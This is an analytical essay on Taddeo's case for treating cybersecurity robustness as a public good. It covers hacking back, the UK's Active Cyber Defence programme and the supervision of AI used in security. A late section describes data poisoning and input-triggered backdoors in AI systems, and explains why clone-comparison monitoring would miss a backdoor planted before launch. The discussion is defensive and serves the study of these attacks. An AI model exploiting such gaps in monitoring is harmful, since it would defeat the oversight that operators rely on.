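Taddeo's argument starts from the high cost of robustness, and AI could reduce part of that cost. Brighi and Chiara note that AI can identify vulnerabilities that a human expert might miss. They list this among the dangers because attackers can use it, but a manufacturer could use it to find and fix flaws before selling a product. AI could also make formal verification cheaper. Unlike testing, which shows how a program behaves on the inputs someone tries, formal verification proves that the program has a certain property on every input the proof covers, and a computer can check the proof.

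A published proof about an open-source library would be close to a true public good, because any number of people could check it and use the library, and nobody could easily stop them. Yet a company might supply the proof without government help if the cost fell below what the company stood to gain. If AI cut the cost of the library audit from £50,000 to £10,000, any of the ten firms would gain by paying for it alone. The condition for market failure, *b* < *c* < *nb*, would no longer hold, because *c* would be less than *b*.

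However, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error doesn't rule out other failures, and no proof about a library will stop a manufacturer from giving every camera the same password. Cheaper software checks also don't remove the cost of hardware. Brighi and Chiara point out that many connected devices have too little processing power or memory for encryption and other security software.

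After someone finds a flaw and writes a patch, every organisation that uses the software still has to install the patch without breaking anything. Rushing a patch can cause an outage, but delaying it leaves the system open to attack. If AI finds flaws faster than organisations can test the patches, they will have to choose between these risks more often.

Taddeo's division of duties leaves out the cost of installing patches safely. If AI makes patches cheaper to write, a larger share of the total expense will fall on the hospitals, banks and public agencies that have to test and install them. If a thousand hospitals run the same software, a public laboratory could test each patch once on a typical hospital system and publish the result for all of them. Taddeo wants the public sector to help pay for testing technologies before they reach the market, and the same argument applies to patches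 released afterward.

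## Why does Taddeo exclude detection and response, and what follows for AI?

Making systems robust mostly takes money and labour. Detecting threats and responding to attacks can also invade people's privacy and provoke further attacks, and Taddeo thinks that calling detection and response public goods would make those harms harder to debate. She accepts that societies could, from an economic point of view, treat both as public goods instead of club goods, but she argues that the public interest doesn't justify it.

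### Monitoring and privacy

Detection depends on monitoring. Taddeo quotes an Israeli company, Unbotify, which collects "every touch event, device motion, or mouse gesture" from its clients' apps and websites. Such monitoring can breach users' privacy and, on a large scale, amount to mass surveillance. A leak of the data can expose users to further risks. She argues that if governments present detection as a public good, the debate may exaggerate the threat and the need for monitoring while playing down the risk to individual rights.

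This is a prediction about public debate, and she offers no evidence for it. Withholding the label wouldn't stop the monitoring. A bank that buys such a service records its customers' mouse movements whatever the service is called, under terms few customers have read. A public service could at least answer to a parliament. But people can change banks more easily than governments, and a public service might also gather in one agency the data that many companies now hold separately.

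### Hacking back

Companies already sell software with set responses that let customers isolate or disable malicious software and botnets. Taddeo fears that wider use of this software would intensify attacks, and that exchanges of attack and response could end in physical damage. Laws could reduce the danger by specifying who may respond, against which targets, by what methods and how forcefully. She thinks such limits would be harder to establish if people saw response as a public good.

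Her argument is strong against hacking back. *UK Active Cyber Defence* (Stevens, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a King's College London study, reports that experts advise against it because victims struggle to identify their attackers, companies can't control escalation, the legal basis is uncertain in most countries, and companies coordinate little with their governments. Suppose an attacker reaches a bank through a hospital's hijacked server. If the bank wipes the server, it harms the hospital, and the attacker moves to another machine. But Taddeo excludes all response, including measures that provoke nobody, such as quarantining an infected attachment on one's own computer.

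Her comparison with national defence also weakens her argument. She uses it to explain how robustness could be a public good, but armies are far more dangerous than playbook software. Calling defence a public good hasn't stopped states from agreeing on laws of war, and people often argue that defence should be left to the state because it is a public good. Someone could similarly call response a public good in order to forbid companies from hacking back.

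Taddeo writes that "a number of US Senators" proposed in 2018 to let companies hack back. The closest match in Stevens and colleagues' account is the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act of 2017, but that was a House bill, so she may have confused the two chambers. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019.

Some analysts see more promise in private defence. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Private Sector Cyber Defense* (2017), states concentrate on their own assets and national infrastructure and have little capacity for other risks, so companies are reluctantly taking more assertive measures. These measures carry substantial risks but could bring lasting benefits if companies follow agreed principles. *Private active cyber defense and (international) cyber security* argues that such proposals try to create a legitimate market through regulation and certification but do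 little to prevent escalation abroad. A government can license a company to enter foreign computers, but other governments don't have to respect the licence.

A narrower rule would let companies block, isolate and deceive attackers inside their own networks but forbid companies from entering anyone else's. That would address most of Taddeo's worry about escalation, but not her worry about privacy.

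### Is robustness enough?

Taddeo wants robustness to be a public good because societies depend on it. If they also depend on detection, the same reasoning implies that cost shouldn't decide who gets it. She avoids this conclusion by claiming that detection and response "are not essential to the security of a system". In her analogy, robustness makes a system solid, while detection and response put a fence around it.

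Yet Taddeo also writes that robustness is essential but not sufficient for limiting the impact of attacks. A thief with a stolen password gives the system a valid input, so even a perfectly robust system will let the thief in. Stricter login checks would stop some thieves, but monitoring is often the only way to notice one who is already inside.

Suppose attackers try to break into a company 1,000 times a year. Robust systems would stop 95% of the attempts, and monitoring would catch 80% of whatever got through before it did any harm. With robustness alone, 50 attempts succeed, compared with 200 with monitoring alone and 10 with both. Robustness achieves more and makes monitoring less valuable, since monitoring stops 800 break-ins on the fragile system but only 40 on the robust one. A company that could lose a fortune in a single break-in would still want to stop those 40. Taddeo's premise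 is therefore plausible for a light bulb but not for a power station, and her argument about the public interest relies heavily on critical infrastructure.

Detection also helps make systems robust. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, which they can't do until someone notices the exploitation.

### Information about threats

In *Cybersecurity and Public Goods*, Rosenzweig asks why Google, one of the world's most technically expert companies, turned to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, for help after disclosing in January 2010 that it had been attacked from China. He answers that Google wanted information about threats to its systems. He considers information about threats and vulnerabilities the one clear public good in cybersecurity, and puts threat information in the same category as national defence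 and clean air. He cites a US government survey in which only 27% of private-sector respondents said they were receiving timely and usable threat information to a great or moderate extent.

Such information is non-excludable only after someone publishes it. The NSA could help Google without helping anyone else, and security companies sell warnings by subscription. Publishing a warning can also make it less useful, because criminals who see their web addresses on a public list will switch to new ones.

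Rosenzweig and Taddeo disagree less than they seem to, because he writes about finished warnings and she writes about the monitoring used to produce them. A list of malicious addresses needn't reveal anyone's mouse movements, but somebody may have had to inspect emails or network traffic to compile it. Rosenzweig distinguishes information about network activity from information about identifiable people, which worries civil libertarians more. A government could treat published warnings as a public good while strictly limiting the data that anyone may collect to produce them.

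Dykstra and Yurcik go beyond shared warnings and propose a federal Cyber Public Health System that would collect data on attacks much as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collects data on disease. Attackers try their techniques on many targets and learn what works, while each defender typically sees only the attacks on its own systems. Nobody knows how many data breaches happened last year, because organisations define "breach" differently and many breaches go unreported. National statistics would help everyone, but no single company has enough reason to pay for them, which is a good argument for public funding.

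Dykstra and Yurcik's argument is weaker as a case for treating all detection as a public good. They define "non-excludable" as meaning that one party's use doesn't prevent another's, which is a definition of non-rivalrous, so they don't show that suppliers of detection can't exclude people. Much of what they want to measure concerns machines, such as how many contain known vulnerabilities, and is less intrusive than recording mouse movements. But the medical analogy makes monitoring look less intrusive than it often is. Disease surveillance relies largely on reports about people who have fallen ill, whereas a network monitor may have to inspect everyone's traffic to find a few infected computers.

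Rosenzweig also points out, in Taddeo's favour, that firewalls can divert attackers to weaker targets. Suppose that thieves break into 10 of 100 similar companies each year, and 50 companies then buy protection that sends the thieves elsewhere. The thieves still rob 10 companies, so the risk to each unprotected company doubles from 10% to 20%. A subsidy for this protection would shift losses to unprotected companies without reducing the total.

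However, robust routers can divert attackers too, and Rosenzweig thinks that almost every security measure makes attacking harder in general. If a company shares what it detects, other companies can block the same attacker, so detection can protect them rather than divert attacks to them. His point about diversion supports Taddeo mainly where companies keep their findings to themselves.

### The UK's Active Cyber Defence programme

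Taddeo's example of detection and response is Active Cyber Defence, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, launched in 2016. The programme deals with common, unsophisticated attacks and began by protecting the public sector. Despite its name, it excludes hacking back. As Stevens and colleagues describe them, not all of its four main services belong to the domains that Taddeo calls active.

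| Service | What it does | Closest domain in Taddeo's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Web Check | Looks for common security flaws in websites | Robustness |
| Mail Check | Makes it harder to forge an organisation's emails | Robustness |
| Protective DNS | Blocks access to known malicious websites | Detection and response |
| Takedown Service | Asks hosting companies to remove fraudulent websites | Response |

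Stevens and colleagues tested the programme against seven criteria for a public good. It fully met three: many people benefit at once, excluding people who don't pay is difficult, and payment isn't closely tied to use. It partly met the other four, including the criterion that people have little choice about using it. They concluded that its outcomes, though not its technologies, could provisionally count as a public good.

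The Takedown Service shows that a response needn't escalate a conflict, since it only sends requests to hosting companies. It got British hosts to remove nearly 140,000 phishing sites, which trick people into revealing passwords and other details. The UK's share of global phishing more than halved, to 2.4%, though some of that fall may have come from criminals moving their sites to hosts in other countries.

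The programme also raised the privacy concerns that Taddeo describes. Critics warned of a "Great British Firewall", and Stevens and colleagues asked whether organisations outside government would want a tool that scans their websites and reports to GCHQ. Yet they found almost no public debate about the programme in its first two years. Taddeo's prediction can't explain that silence, since the silence came before they recommended the public-good label. They used the label to demand more scrutiny, including annual reports and reviews by a parliamentary committee. One sympathetic study, written with help from NCSC staff, can't show how the public would react, but the label evidently doesn't have to weaken oversight.

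The NCSC has since reduced its role. In August 2024, Whitehouse and Ellison announced in *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0* that the NCSC would provide only what the market could not, and would try to hand over most of its successful new services within three years. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Set to Retire Web Check and Mail Check Tools* (2025) reports that the NCSC then told organisations to find alternatives to the two tools, which it planned to retire by 31 March 2026.

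Meanwhile, the NCSC extended its blocking of malicious websites to the wider public through Share and Defend, a service that passes threat data to internet providers. TechRadar's *UK cybercrime agency blocks nearly 1 billion access attempts to malicious websites* reports that the service stopped that many attempts in just under a year. Each blocked attempt isn't necessarily a prevented crime, since one infected computer may try the same address thousands of times.

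For these services, the UK has done the reverse of what Taddeo recommends by leaving two robustness services to the market and keeping a detection service public. The reason is economic, since a company can sell website checks to individual customers, while an internet provider that blocks a malicious site can protect all its customers at once. As a result, organisations such as small charities may now have to pay for website checks or go without.

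### Why AI needs supervision

Taddeo says little about AI in her article on public goods. In the same year, *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword* (Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi, 2019) described how AI could serve all three domains. It could make systems more robust by helping software test and repair itself. It could detect anomalies and help analysts find information about threats. It could also respond to attacks by creating decoys, defeating attackers without human help, and possibly launching more aggressive counter-operations each time. Taddeo and her coauthors count the ability to strike back at anonymous attackers as a strategic advantage, which is in tension with her warnings about escalation.

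Attackers used to aim mostly to steal data or break systems, but they may now try to take control of an AI system and change its behaviour. In one study that Taddeo and colleagues cite, adding 8% false data to a drug-dosing system's training data changed the doses by about 75% for half of the patients. An attacker may also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers.

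Testing can't rule such problems out, because there are too many possible inputs. For example, if each pixel in a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels can only stay the same, become slightly lighter or become slightly darker, the image has 3^10,000 possible versions, a number with 4,772 digits.

For this reason, Taddeo and colleagues reject trust in AI for cybersecurity. They define trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how the other party performs it. Trust makes sense only if past behaviour is a good guide to future behaviour, but a system with a dormant backdoor can have a perfect record. They instead recommend reliance, which means delegating the task while supervising it and keeping the ability to stop it. For AI that protects critical infrastructure, they want standards with three requirements.

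1. Suppliers should develop their models in house and collect and check the training data themselves, because outside services such as cloud computing give attackers another way in.
2. Suppliers should train their models against other AI systems that attack them, and standards should specify how sophisticated those attacks must be.
3. Suppliers should run a clone of each system in a controlled environment, test it with simulated attacks, and constantly compare the deployed system with it. If the two diverge by more than a set amount, the supplier should get an alert.

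The clone could reveal an attacker who corrupts the deployed system after launch. It would be less useful against a backdoor planted before launch, because the clone would contain it too. If both systems received the triggering input, they would misbehave identically and cause no alert. Taddeo and colleagues don't specify how suppliers should match the inputs, and systems given different inputs might diverge even without an attack. The in-house rule would also exclude any product that a security company builds on another company's general-purpose model.

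Taddeo and colleagues don't connect these requirements with her argument about public goods, but together they create two difficulties. The first is that robust AI now depends on constant monitoring, which her scheme assigns to detection. A society that treated robust AI as a public good would therefore have to accept some monitoring as part of that good. She could reply that the clone monitors a machine, not people, but an engineer investigating an alert about a bank's fraud detector would probably need to see the customer behaviour that the detector takes as input.

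The other difficulty is cost. Taddeo and colleagues concede that the requirements may be too expensive for average commercial products, and that small and medium-sized businesses may adopt them only in part. That would bring back the exclusion by cost that she opposes. Small suppliers would also have to charge each customer far more than large suppliers would, as with the cost of checking a router's software.

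Taddeo asks only for robustness adequate to the purpose, so she could answer that a bakery doesn't need the same protection as a power station. But a small company may write software for the power station. A public laboratory, like the one suggested earlier for hospital patches, could lower the cost by testing AI systems for many small suppliers.

AI is strengthening attackers as well as defenders. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The agency blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations with old weaknesses that AI can find and exploit, much as Taddeo blames price competition for fragile devices. The UK is building defensive AI agents for detection, analysis and response, according to the NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026).

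### Limits on states

Taddeo's article on public goods concentrates on companies' responses, but states can do more damage. Taddeo and Floridi warn in *Regulate Artificial Intelligence To Avert Cyber Arms Race* (*Nature*, 2018) that increasingly aggressive AI-driven responses could eventually lead to a physical attack. They think AI makes deterrence possible because it can neutralise the source of an attack without identifying the person or state behind it. But the source may be an innocent party's hijacked computer, like the hospital server in the earlier example, and the response would then punish that party instead of the attacker.

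In 2017, a United Nations expert group failed to agree on whether existing laws on self-defence and armed conflict applied in cyberspace. Taddeo and Floridi want NATO and the EU to prepare for a new agreement. They would have states define "red lines" between legitimate and illegitimate targets and decide what counts as a proportionate response. They suggest defining what states may not attack by using criteria the EU already had for identifying critical infrastructure, such as health systems and water supplies.

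They also want allies to test AI defences against one another before deploying them, and to share any fatal vulnerabilities they find in important systems. An authority such as the UN Security Council would rule on violations, and states that broke the rules would face economic or political sanctions.

The Security Council would struggle to enforce such rules, because the United States, Russia and China disagreed in 2017 and each can veto its decisions. Tests between allies are more practical, since they don't need a rival's consent. But if allies tell only each other about a flaw in widely used software, everyone else who uses it remains exposed. The tests would help make robustness a public good only if the software's makers also learned about the flaws and fixed them for everyone.

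In a more recent interview, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, Taddeo and Sutcliffe (2025) discuss how people can keep control of such systems. Taddeo thinks it would be reckless for states to reject AI in defence, but calls it "a fragile technology" and wants citizens to scrutinise its use. She cares less about who presses the button than about whether people can unplug a system in time when it makes a mistake. That requires staff with enough training to recognise the mistake and enough time and autonomy to intervene.

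Cyberattacks may not leave operators time to stop an AI system's mistakes. If the system strikes back within a second and its operator needs a minute to notice an error, unplugging it can prevent only the later strikes. Quarantining a file is easy to reverse, so a system could safely do that on its own. But a person would have to approve the action before the system disables a computer on someone else's network.
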